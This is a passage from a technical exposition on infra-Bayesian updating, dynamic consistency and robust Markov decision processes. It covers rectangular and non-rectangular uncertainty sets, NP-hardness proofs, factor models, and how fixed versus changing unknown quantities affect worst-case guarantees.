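The agent's choice also depends on rewards that it can no longer receive. After "not green", it prefers blue if green would have paid 1 and red if green would have paid nothing, although the remaining bets are the same in both cases. This violates what economists call consequentialism (not the ethical theory), the principle that choices ignore whatever might have happened but did not. Epstein and Schneider's first axiom imposes this principle.

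Lost rewards can even affect which hypothesis the evidence favours. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that allows any number of blue balls from 0 to 60 and one that fixes the number at 30, and averages their worst-case values. The update then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its own $W(1) - W(0)$. For the second hypothesis, which is a single distribution, this factor is the ordinary probability of the news, 2/3. For the looser hypothesis, it is 1 if green pays 1 and 1/3 if green pays nothing. The same news therefore raises the looser hypothesis's weight to 3/5 if green pays 1 but lowers it to 1/3 if green pays nothing.

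### Consistency without consequentialism

Kosoy has acknowledged that the update rule was not new. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given an equivalent rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, expressed through preferences over actions. They also examined maximum-likelihood updating, which agrees with the infra-Bayesian update in the urn example if green pays 1.

A fixed rule of this kind cannot work in both columns of the table. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, illustrate this with an urn of the same structure. Many people choose red when green pays nothing and blue when green pays 1, because these are the bets with known odds. Once green is ruled out, the two problems are identical to a consequentialist, who considers only what can still happen. A consequentialist must therefore choose the same colour in both and abandon one of the original choices.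 Epstein and Schneider avoid this by changing the initial ranking of the bets, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff keep the ranking and give up consequentialism, as infra-Bayesians do.

But their method differs from the infra-Bayesian one. It applies Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, and which ones depends on the news, the available plans and the plan the agent chose. In their example, with the colours renamed to match the urn here, blue has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Applying Bayes' rule to every prior gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7 after "not green". If green pays nothing, their method keeps only the priors that give red a probability of at least 1/2 after the news, so the agent stays with red. If green pays 1, it keeps only those that give red at most 1/2, so the agent stays with blue.

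Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent's beliefs have to depend on the problem. With only the original options, a single prior that gives red exactly 1/2 would seem to work in both problems, so they add a third option that pays 19/36 on either red or blue and leaves the payment on green unchanged. The best plans beforehand remain the same, but to follow them the agent now needs a probability of red of at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second. No single prior satisfies both conditions.

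This method works for every maxmin preference and every event that has positive probability under all the priors. The updated belief is again an ordinary credal set, a property that Hanany and Klibanoff call closure in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008). They argue that a type of preference that is appealing before the news should stay appealing afterwards. A rule by Machina and Schmeidler, like the infra-Bayesian update, ranks options by inserting them into the original plan. Hanany and Klibanoff reject this rule because it can change a preference's type.

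Hanany and Klibanoff's consistency condition requires only that the chosen plan remain optimal, and they show that many stronger conditions are impossible to meet with ordinary sets of priors. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking of all the ways to continue, including those the agent did not choose. It can do so because it allows a larger class of beliefs than ordinary sets of priors, and updating a belief in this class gives another belief in the class.

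### Knox's case against consequentialism

Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, argues that consequentialism loses its appeal once an agent has several priors. An agent that faces an unexpected choice after learning something new can "step back to time zero" and rank the options with its full original set of priors, taking into account what might have happened. Knox sees nothing inconsistent in this. The infra-Bayesian constants are a way to store the information this ranking requires.

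Knox also objects that the rectangular hull discards facts. With the hull of the full urn, a ticket that pays 100 dollars on red is worth only about 11 dollars, so an investor would pay up to 22 dollars to swap it for a ticket with a known one-in-three chance of the same prize.

A similar problem arises over time. Suppose an asset does well or badly in each of two periods. One ticket pays 1 if a good period is followed by a bad one, and another pays 1 for the opposite order. An investor who believes the chance of a good period is the same both times should value the tickets equally and gain nothing by tossing a coin between them. If that chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each ticket is worth at least $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and so is the coin toss. In a rectangular set, the chance can change after the first period. Each ticket is then worth $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, while the coin toss is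 worth 0.2. The investor would therefore pay extra to randomize over the order, even though the investor believes the order makes no difference.

In Knox's portfolio example, the risky asset gains 25% or loses 20% in each of two periods, and the safe asset gains 2.5%. The chance of a gain is the same in both periods, either 0.75 or 0.25, and the priors give 0.75 a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. An investor with this set of priors holds only the safe asset at first, then buys the risky one after a gain and bets against it after a loss. An investor with the rectangular hull holds only the safe asset in both periods. Knox reports that the second investor would need about 38.6% more initial wealth to be as well off as the first, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, since Knox's formula gives about 1.6%. Using the hull therefore clearly changes the investor's behaviour but appears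 to cause only a small loss.

### Rectangularity and the recursion

The infra-Bayesian update protects a plan that the agent has already made, but it does not replace rectangularity's other use, which is to help the agent find that plan. If $C$ is rectangular, the worst case splits at the news, as in Shapiro's decomposition. The option $f$ then affects $W(f)$ only through its own worst-case expectation after $L$, and $W(f)$ never falls when that expectation rises. The agent can therefore find a best option after $L$ without knowing $g$. Backward recursion depends on this, because the agent chooses what to do in each later state before considering how it might get there. In a crisp infra-MDP, the agent can ignore the constants when it plans.

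Without rectangularity, the best choice after $L$ may depend on $g$, and $g$ depends on what the agent would do if $L$ did not occur. That choice may depend on what the agent would do after $L$. The agent can't settle either choice first, so it has to compare whole plans. It also can't treat two histories alike just because they end in the same state, since the rewards it missed along the way may differ. With two possible states per period, there are more than a billion histories after 30 periods.

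Knox points out that dynamic programming can still help. For any one prior, the agent can solve an ordinary problem backwards. It can then look for the prior with the lowest optimal value. This works in the portfolio example because a single number describes each prior and because swapping the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the value. In general, this method doesn't work for a large set of kernels.

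Kosoy defends dynamic consistency as useful for learning. Researchers measure a learner's regret from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm meant to keep regret low should stay consistent with that standpoint. But in a later comment, Kosoy doubted that infra-Bayesianism had needed a good update rule to get its guarantees, and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. Kosoy's first results on such algorithms pointed towards a class of beliefs even narrower than credal sets, which would not need the constants.

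## Why are non-rectangular sets hard, and which can still be solved?

Suppose a game has two stages. Stage one pays 1 with probability $p$, and stage two pays 1 with probability $1-p$. The planner doesn't know $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1 but is the same in both stages. The expected total is $p + (1-p) = 1$ for every $p$, so the planner should choose the game over a guaranteed 0.8.

This game's uncertainty set is not rectangular because Nature's choice in stage one fixes its choice in stage two. The rectangular hull removes that link. Nature then sets $p=0$ in stage one and $p=1$ in stage two, which makes the game worth 0, so the planner takes the 0.8.

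Backward induction gives the same wrong answer even if we apply it to the original set. At stage two, the worst case is $p=1$, with value 0. Backward induction carries only that 0 back to stage one, where the worst case is $p=0$, although $p$ must be the same at both stages. A correct calculation would carry back the whole function $1-p$, add $p$ to it, and then take the minimum. This is easy with one unknown number. In a larger problem, the function has many arguments. It is a polynomial whose degree can grow with the length of the path, because the probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, and minimising such a polynomial can be very hard.

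Using the hull never overstates what a policy guarantees, because it only gives Nature more options, but the resulting guarantee can be worthless, as it is here.

Adding a decision between the stages also makes the planner change its mind, as in the urn example. Suppose the planner can leave after stage one with a sure reward of 0.3. The plan to stay guarantees a total of 1, but a planner who recomputes the worst case at stage two assigns staying a value of 0 and leaves.

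### Evaluating one policy

For a general convex uncertainty set, it is NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case reward of a given policy falls below a given number. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) credits the hardness result to Le Tallec's 2007 thesis, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), and Goh and colleagues (2018).

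Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues in which the uncertainty set is a polytope. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given $n$ towns and a map of one-way roads, whether there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

1. Each town becomes a state, and there is only one action. A traveller starts at home and earns 1 in every period spent there, and nothing elsewhere.
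2. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of a town must sum to 1, as always, but so must the probabilities of the roads into it.
3. The condition on incoming roads links the states, so the set is not rectangular. It also implies that the average time between visits home is at most $n$ periods.
4. Nature wants these gaps to be long, but it also wants them to be regular. With $\gamma=0.9$, a gap of exactly 4 periods multiplies the next reward by 0.656. Gaps of 2 and 6 periods with equal probability have the same average length, but multiply it by 0.671 on average. The total reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this bound only if every gap lasts exactly $n$ periods.
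5. Nature can make every gap last $n$ periods if and only if the map has a round trip through all the towns. Random choices of road do not help, because any kernel that meets the conditions is a mixture of deterministic ones, and each of these would have to contain the full round trip.

With four towns and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst case is about 2.91 if the round trip exists. If the roads only join the towns in two separate pairs, the traveller is home every second period and earns about 5.26. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the route problem quickly. Without the condition on incoming roads, Nature could choose the road out of each town separately, and value iteration would find the worst case.

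The traveller makes no decisions, so all the difficulty is in Nature's choice of kernel. The total reward depends on the policy in much the same way as it depends on the kernel, but finding the best policy for a known kernel is easy because a policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another. Nature's options need not form a product over states in this way, so its choice in one state may restrict its choices in others.

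### Two kernels are enough

Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) studies finite-horizon problems in which Nature has only two kernels. We can easily evaluate a policy by computing its reward under each kernel and taking the lower one, but finding the best Markov policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément and colleagues' conclusion that the hardness of the full problem lies in evaluating policies is therefore too strong as a general rule.

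The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Round $t$ has a prize $w_t$ and two actions. Under the first kernel, only the first action wins the prize, and under the second kernel, only the second action does. Suppose a deterministic Markov policy takes the first action in the rounds of a set $S$. It earns the sum of the prizes in $S$ under the first kernel and the sum of the others under the second. Its guarantee is the smaller sum, which can reach half the total only if an equal split exists. With prizes of 3, 5, 6 and 8, the best guarantee is 11, half the total, because $3+8 = 5+6$. With 3, 5, 6 and 10, half the total is 12, but the best guarantee is still 11 because no equal split exists.

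A policy that tosses a fair coin in every round earns half of every prize under both kernels, so this version is easy if the planner may randomize. Li therefore builds a second problem in which randomizing has a price. Each round has up to two decisions between left and right. Under the first kernel, going left at the first decision costs $w_t$ and leads to the second decision, where going left again costs another 1. Going right at either decision ends the round at no further cost. The second kernel swaps left and right. If the policy goes left with probability $x$ at the first decision and $y$ at the second, its expected rewards in the round are

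$$-x(w_t + y) \quad\text{and}\quad -(1-x)(w_t + 1 - y).$$

Their sum is $-w_t - [\,xy + (1-x)(1-y)\,]$. The bracket is zero only if the policy picks one direction with certainty at the first decision and the other with certainty at the second. The guarantee can therefore equal minus half the sum of the $w_t$ only if the policy never randomizes and the numbers have an equal split.

Earlier proofs for finite sets of kernels let the number of kernels grow with the problem, so they did not settle the case of two. Li's proofs, however, depend on the restriction to Markov policies. Li imposes it because storing a history-dependent policy can take memory that grows exponentially with the horizon. In the first problem, a planner would need only a little memory to do better than any Markov policy. With prizes of 3, 5, 6 and 8, the planner could toss a coin in round one, see which kernel is in force,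 and win every later prize. This guarantees 20.5, while no Markov policy guarantees more than 11.

### Uncertain rewards

If the rewards are uncertain too, even an (s,a)-rectangular set of kernels can lead to an NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément proves this using the Clique problem, which is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. The robust MDP has one uncertain state and one action. Nature chooses a distribution $x$ over people, and the next state is drawn from $x$. Every distribution is allowed, so the kernels alone form an (s,a)-rectangular set. The reward for moving to a person is minus the total probability that $x$ gives to that person's acquaintances.

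The expected reward is then the negative of the probability that two independent draws from $x$ pick two people who know each other. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, its lowest value is $-1 + 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest group. If the group has three members, Nature gives each of them probability 1/3, and the expected reward is $-2/3$. Computing the worst case therefore also gives $\omega$. Nature's options form a polytope, but the expected reward is quadratic because it multiplies probabilities by rewards, and Nature chooses both. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding this proof, and points to a closely related result for finite uncertainty sets by Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues in *Revisiting subgradient dominance in robust MDPs* (2026).

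The problem does not arise if the reward does not depend on the next state, because then there is no product to minimise. The usual recursion works for any compact, convex, s-rectangular set of such rewards and kernels.

Appel and Kosoy's joint kernel avoids the product in another way, because expected values are linear in a joint distribution over the reward and the next state. Clique is still hard, so a credal set equivalent to Nature's options in the example cannot, in general, have a description that is both short and easy to optimise over, unless P = NP.

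If only the rewards are uncertain and the kernel is known, no rectangularity is necessary. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The total reward is $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in $r$. The planner can choose the frequencies $\mu$ directly, subject to linear constraints, and then read off a policy. With a list of candidate reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, this gives the linear program

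$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomize. If the two stages of the opening game gave certain rewards of $p$ and $1-p$, instead of a reward of 1 with those probabilities, this method would correctly value the game at 1.

### In what sense rectangularity is necessary

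Grand-Clément and colleagues call an uncertainty set s-tractable if the worst-case Bellman recursion gives the correct value of a policy for all discount factors, starting distributions and rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state. They prove that a compact convex set is s-tractable if and only if it is s-rectangular. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for the optimal value.

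The familiar recursion gives one direction. The other can be shown using a discount factor of zero, so that only one transition matters, and a random starting state. The recursion minimises separately in each state and averages the results, but the true worst case has to use one kernel for all states. The two agree for every reward function only if, for each reward function, a single kernel is worst in every state.

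Suppose a kernel in the s-rectangular hull is missing from the original set. Because the set is convex, some linear function is lower at the missing kernel than anywhere in the set. If we use the coefficients of this function as rewards, the recursion gives too low a value. In the opening game, the missing kernel is the one in which both stages fail. If a fair coin decides which stage to play, the true value is 1/2, but the recursion gives 0.

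A second theorem concerns policies that are optimal from every starting distribution. With at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set has such a policy for all rewards and discount factors if and only if it is s-rectangular. An example with $\gamma=0$, so that only the first reward counts, shows what goes wrong otherwise. In state A, the best action has expected reward $1-p$. In state B, a safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise. Starting from B, the safe action is best, because $p$ might be 0. If a fair coin picks the starting state, always playing safe in B guarantees 0, because $p$ might be 1. Taking the risky action half the time gives

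$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1) = \tfrac14$$

for every $p$. The gamble in B protects against a bad result in A, so the best action in B depends on how likely the planner was to start in A.

If we also require this policy to be deterministic, the convex hull of the set must be (s,a)-rectangular. So among compact sets, the robust MDPs that always have a deterministic policy of this kind are exactly those that become infra-MDPs when we take convex hulls.

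These theorems are about all possible rewards and recursion on the original states. Grand-Clément and colleagues use "tractable" in this narrower sense when they write that only s-rectangular models are tractable in all generality. The theorems do not show that every non-rectangular set leads to an NP-hard problem. For example, a set of two kernels is generally not rectangular, but we can evaluate any stationary policy by solving two systems of linear equations.

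They call a set weakly s-tractable if the recursion is correct whenever the reward depends only on the current state and action, as $r(s,a)$ has so far. The next state then matters to Nature only through its value $V(s')$. The set is weakly s-tractable if and only if, for every stationary policy and every vector $V$, one kernel minimises the expected value of the next state from all states at once. The opening game fails this test because the minimising $p$ is low in stage one and high in stage two. If both stages paid 1 with probability $p$, the minimiser would be $p=0$ in both, and the link between them would not matter.

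The recursion always computes the value for the s-rectangular hull. If it is also correct for the original set, every stationary policy has the same worst case over both sets. A weakly tractable set is therefore no less pessimistic than its hull, and Grand-Clément and colleagues call its non-rectangularity "useless".

### Factor models

The best-known weakly tractable sets describe all transitions with a few shared factors. A set is r-rectangular if its kernels have the form

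$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i, \qquad w^i \in \mathcal{W}^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known probabilities. Each factor $w^i$ is a distribution over next states, and Nature picks it from a set $\mathcal{W}^i$ independently of the other factors. The same factor can appear in the transitions from many states, so the set of kernels is usually not rectangular.

Goh and colleagues introduced this model for evaluating policies, in a paper on the cost-effectiveness of medical innovations. Goyal and Grand-Clément extended it to finding optimal policies in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (2023). Both papers describe the problem as tractable. But Grand-Clément proves in the notes of November 2026 that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general r-rectangular polytopes, even with a single factor.

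The two claims make different assumptions about rewards. In the hardness proof, the state in every period after the first is a person in a network, drawn from one distribution $w$ that Nature chose at the start. The reward is 0 if two successive people are different and know each other, and 1 otherwise. To minimize the reward, Nature puts equal probability on the members of the largest group who all know each other. If that group has $\omega$ members, the expected reward per period is $1/\omega$, so computing it again means solving Clique. This proof needs a reward that depends on both the current state and the next one.

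If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the early claims hold, because we can split each transition into two steps. The first step draws a factor $i$ with the known probabilities $u_{sa}$ and moves to a new state for that factor. The second step draws the next ordinary state from $w^i$. Nature now acts only in the factor states, and its choices there are independent, so the larger problem is (s,a)-rectangular with $r$ extra states. Each original period takes two steps, so the discount factor per step is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The construction fails for rewards that depend on the next state, because that state is drawn from a factor state, which does not record where the transition began.

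We can also keep the original states and replace the set with its (s,a)-rectangular hull. For any values $V$, the choice of $w^i$ with the lowest expected $V$ is worst in every state where the factor appears, so Nature never has to trade off one state against another. An infra-MDP on the original states therefore has the same maximin value as the factor model. The factors can still help with estimation, since data from many states can be used to estimate each factor and may justify smaller sets $\mathcal{W}^i$.

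For the harder rewards, Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a single factor in which no stationary policy is optimal. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best stationary policy guarantees about $-3.33$, while a policy that uses the state in period one as evidence about the factor guarantees about $-2.66$.

The model keeps its good properties under two extensions, again when rewards do not depend on the next state. In the first, nature can also choose the weights $u_{sa}$, independently for each state-action pair. In the second, some states can have s-rectangular uncertainty while the rest share factors.

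### Limiting how often things go wrong

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a model in which the link between states does make a difference, in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). There is a nominal model $\hat P$, and Nature may depart from it at most $k$ times along any path. We can solve this problem by adding the number of remaining departures to the state. Let $V_j(s)$ be the value of state $s$ when Nature has $j$ departures left. $V_0$ is the ordinary value under $\hat P$, and for $j \ge 1$

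$$V_j(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min\Big\{ \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)V_j(s'),\;\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')V_{j-1}(s') \Big\} \Big].$$

The first term in the braces is the value if Nature follows the nominal model, and the second is the value if it uses one departure.

Suppose the tigers' nominal risk without management is 0.08 a year, and it can rise to 0.2 in at most $k$ bad years. With $\gamma=0.9$, doing nothing every year guarantees the following:

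| Bad years allowed | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.81 |
| 1 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 4.73 |
| 3 | 4.41 |
| No limit | 3.57 |

Managing every year is worth about 5.19 in every row, so one bad year makes the two plans almost equal, and two make managing clearly better. In each case, Nature uses its bad years as early as it can, because discounting and the chance that extinction has already happened make later ones less harmful.

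Including the count in the state makes the model (s,a)-rectangular and therefore equivalent to an infra-MDP, but the planner must be able to observe the count. Grand-Clément stresses that this requirement is a major departure from the usual robust MDP. The conservation group could not observe the count because it never learns the risk in a given year.

The same researchers generalised the model in *Robust MDPs with k-Rectangular Uncertainty* (2016). The horizon is finite, no path visits a state twice, and the planner sees the full distribution that Nature chose in each state it has visited. Those choices may rule out some kernels and so limit Nature's later choices. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of future states, the earlier choices can leave at most $k$ different sets of options. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices have no effect. A limit of $K$ departures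 gives $k=K+1$, because only the number of departures so far matters.

To solve a k-rectangular problem, we extend the state with a label for the remaining set of options. This makes the state space at most $k$ times as large, and backward induction works again. Suppose that $p$ in the opening game must be either 0 or 1. After stage one, the label records the value of $p$, so stage two is worth 1 if $p=0$ and 0 if $p=1$. Stage one then has the value $\min\{0+1,\; 1+0\} = 1$, which is correct. If $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many labels and the set is not k-rectangular for any $k$.

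A finite set can also need many labels, because each label records which candidate kernels are still possible. Ten kernels can need up to 1,023 labels. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the method to an infinite horizon, where paths return to the same states.

Risk aversion leads to another kind of limit on Nature. The conditional value at risk at level $\lambda$ is the average total reward over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. For a fixed policy, it equals the worst-case expected total reward when Nature may change the transition probabilities, depending on the history, as long as no complete path becomes more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely. At $\lambda=0.05$, this limit is a factor of 20. The limit applies to the whole path rather than to each period separately, so the set is not rectangular.

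Applying the risk measure again in every period restores the recursion, but Nature can then use a factor of 20 at each step, or 400 over two steps. The result may also depend on when the planner learns about a reward, not only on the distribution of the total reward.

### Searching without a recursion

A statistical estimate of a kernel often comes with a single limit on its total error. Suppose each of 100 stages gives a reward of 1 with an estimated probability of 0.8. If every probability may be too high by 0.1, the worst-case expected total is 70. If instead the squares of the errors may sum to at most $0.1^2$, the expected total is lowest when each probability is 0.01 lower, which gives 79. The second set is a ball in the $L_2$ norm, and it is not rectangular because a larger error in one stage reduces the error allowed in the others.

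Kumar, Gupta and colleagues study uncertainty sets that are $L_p$ balls in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). An $L_p$ ball is a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among the state-action pairs. The usual recursion evaluates a policy for a given division, so Nature only has to find the worst division. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues derive a dual form of this problem and use it to evaluate policies. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, which covers arbitrary convex sets and whose proof relies on a polytope built to fit a particular map of roads.

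For less regular sets, Mengmeng Li, Kuhn and Sutter use random search in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023). Their Langevin method starts from some kernel, takes a small step that lowers the policy's reward, adds random noise, and returns to the uncertainty set if it has left. The noise lets the search escape kernels that are only locally the worst, so it finds the worst kernel overall, but inefficiently. A second, deterministic method is faster but only approximate, and its error depends on how far the set is from being rectangular.

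Finding a good policy this way requires a second search, over policies, and that search can get stuck as well. Li constructs a problem with two kernels and two successive choices between left and right. In terms of rewards, left then right earns 0, right then left earns 1, and repeating the same direction loses 1. The two kernels swap the labels of the states in between, so a Markov policy gains nothing by treating those states differently. If the policy first goes right with probability $x$, its best guarantee is

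$$\max\{-x,\; 2x-1\}.$$

The guarantee is 0 at $x=0$, falls to $-1/3$ at $x=1/3$, and then rises to 1 at $x=1$. A gradient method that starts near $x=0$ therefore moves back to $x=0$ and never reaches the better policy at $x=1$.

Ordinary MDPs have no such traps, and Li suggests a way to rule them out for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets too. For general sets, a proof would work if every policy had a unique worst kernel, but that condition is hard to verify without a recursion. For a finite list of kernels, Li shows that the condition holds only if the same kernel is worst for every policy, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP.

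## How does each framework treat a quantity that is unknown but fixed?

A delivery drone drifts off course with a probability its operator does not know. The probability is the same on every flight if a dented blade causes the drift, but changes over time if the cause is wind. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate static uncertainty, where Nature sets the unknown quantity once, from dynamic uncertainty, where Nature can set it again at every step. Some cases lie in between, such as when a city moves its drone detectors around for a while and then leaves them in place.

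If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the agent sees the state, the best guarantee is the same whether the unknown quantity stays fixed or changes over time. Otherwise the best guarantees can differ a lot, because an agent can learn a quantity that stays fixed.

### Three moments at which Nature can choose

Grand-Clément describes three models in which Nature picks a new kernel from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ in every period. They differ in what Nature has seen before it picks.

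1. **Nature sees the current state and action.** This is the timing that turns a robust MDP into an infra-MDP, because the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set takes the place of $\mathcal{U}$.
2. **Nature sees the state but not the action.** Only the options at each state matter, so the smallest s-rectangular set takes the place of $\mathcal{U}$. Some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomize.
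3. **Nature sees neither.** It knows the previous state and action, and it must pick one kernel for all the states the process might now be in. Links between states therefore still limit it.

In the first two models, the agent can learn nothing from the past about what Nature will do next. This makes them easier to solve than the original problem, in which the kernel is fixed and comes from a non-rectangular set.

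In the third model, Nature faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which is an MDP whose decision-maker receives observations that may not reveal the state. Nature does not know the current state, but it knows its distribution $b$, having picked that distribution one period earlier. For a stationary policy $\pi$, the worst-case value satisfies a recursion over distributions instead of states:

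$$w(b) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_s b(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, w\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \Big].$$

The agent's best policy may now depend on time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the process starts in state A or B with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal from A. Under the first kernel, action 1 reaches the goal from A, and B leads to a dead end. Under the second kernel, action 2 reaches the goal from A, and B leads to A, which gives the agent another chance. The wrong action in A always leads to the dead end. Let $\gamma = 1/2$, and let $z$ be the probability of action 1 in A in the first period. The agent can guarantee

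$$\min\left\{ \frac{z}{2},\;\; \frac{1-z}{2} + \frac18 \right\}.$$

The 1/8 is the value of starting in B, moving to A and tossing a fair coin there. The best choice is $z = 5/8$, which guarantees 5/16. After the first period Nature can work out the state, so the agent should toss a fair coin. A stationary policy has to use the same probability in both periods, so it guarantees at most 3/10.

### One unknown number, several guarantees

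Grand-Clément's example with a good and a bad state shows how much the timing can matter. Action 1 leads to the good state, which pays 1, with probability $p$, and action 2 does so with probability $1-p$. Here $p$ is either 0 or 1, so in any round one action works and the other fails. A round takes two periods, and the rewards arrive in periods 1, 3, 5 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that knew $p$ would earn

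$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.74.$$

Suppose first that Nature resets $p$ in every round. If Nature does this after seeing the agent's action, it can always make that action fail, so the agent can guarantee nothing. If Nature has to reset $p$ before the agent acts, an agent that chooses by a fair coin toss succeeds half the time and guarantees 2.37. No policy guarantees more, because Nature can always make the less likely action the one that works.

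Now suppose that $p$ never changes. A stationary policy cannot use the result of its first try, so its best option is to toss a fair coin in every round, which again guarantees 2.37.

The policy that learns from its first toss succeeds half the time in the first round and always after that, which gives

$$\gamma\left(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx 0.9 \times (0.5 + 4.263) \approx 4.29.$$

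This is the best possible guarantee. For any policy, the chances of success in the first round under $p=0$ and $p=1$ add up to 1, so one of them is at most 1/2.

If Nature foresees how the coin will land, it can choose $p$ so that the first try fails. The agent then loses the whole first reward of 0.9 and earns $4.74 - 0.9 = 3.84$. An agent that learns but never randomizes has the same guarantee.

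| How Nature sets $p$ | Agent's policy | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Every round, after the action | Any | 0 |
| Every round, before the action | Any | 2.37 |
| Once | Stationary | 2.37 |
| Once, foreseeing the coin toss | Any | 3.84 |
| Once, without foreseeing it | Any | 4.29 |

The learning policy does badly if $p$ can change. If Nature resets $p$ before each action, it can predict which action the policy will repeat and make that action fail. The policy then earns only 0.45, its expected reward from the first round. A more cautious agent could learn in the same way but return permanently to tossing coins after the first surprise. It still earns 4.29 if $p$ is fixed, and it guarantees about 2.00 if $p$ can change before each action. The worst case is a surprise in the second round, which lowers its expected reward by $\gamma^3/2$, or about 0.36, compared with tossing coins throughout.

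### A hidden starting state

An infra-MDP with only the states "choice", "good" and "bad" cannot keep $p$ fixed, so its guarantee is 0.

Instead, we can make $p$ a hidden part of the state. An infra-POMDP is an infra-MDP with a map from states to observations, which determines what the agent sees, and a credal set that describes the initial state. In the example, each state is a pair such as (choice, 0) or (good, 1). The agent sees only the first part, and the second part is $p$, which never changes. Once we know $p$, every transition is certain, so each $T(s,a)$ contains a single distribution. The initial credal set contains every distribution over (choice, 0) and (choice, 1).

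Nature then chooses only the probability $q$ that $p=1$. The learning policy earns 4.29 for every $q$. At $q = 1/2$ no policy earns more, so 4.29 is the maximin value.

A credal set must be convex, but convexity doesn't lower the guarantee here. Adding mixtures of the distributions over histories that the two kernels produce leaves it at 4.29, because with $q = 1/2$ Nature in effect tosses one coin before the start, and the first result shows how it landed. Adding mixtures of the kernels themselves lowers the guarantee to 2.37, because with $p = 1/2$ Nature tosses a new coin in every round, and the first result doesn't help predict the next.

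The same representation appears in robust control. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) study a finite list of POMDPs, one of which is true throughout. Such a list might come from experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird population. They prove that any such list is equivalent to a single POMDP whose initial distribution Nature chooses. The proof adds a state label recording which environment is true.

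The solution method computes the value of each deterministic policy from each possible hidden start. A linear program then finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case value. In the example, trying action 1 first has value 3.84 if $p=0$ and 4.74 if $p=1$, while trying action 2 first has value 4.74 if $p=0$ and 3.84 if $p=1$. Mixing the two policies equally gives 4.29 in both cases.

### Two hypotheses instead of one model

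An infra-Bayesian agent can also treat $p=0$ and $p=1$ as separate hypotheses, each an ordinary MDP with a value of 4.74. We then judge the agent by how far it falls short of the value of the true hypothesis. The learning policy falls short by 0.45 under either hypothesis, and the coin-tossing policy by 2.37.

In this example, both representations favour the same policy because the two hypotheses have the same value. If the good state instead gives a reward of 1 when $p=1$ but only 0.1 when $p=0$, the best possible value is 4.74 under $p=1$ and 0.47 under $p=0$. An agent that plans for the worst case in the infra-POMDP starts with action 2, which guarantees 0.47. It has no reason to get more than 0.47 under $p=1$, because that wouldn't improve its worst case.

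To keep its shortfall small under both hypotheses, an agent has to take advantage of $p=1$ if it is true. It should start with action 1 with probability 10/11 and then repeat whichever action works. Its shortfall is then about 0.08 under either hypothesis, whereas always starting with action 2 would give a shortfall of 0.9 if $p=1$.

### Causal laws and infra-POMDPs

No infra-MDP with observable states can express the causal law of the two coins with biases 1/4 and 3/4. An infra-POMDP can express it by making the choice of coin part of the hidden state. Every infra-POMDP gives rise to a crisp causal law, and all crisp causal laws arise this way.

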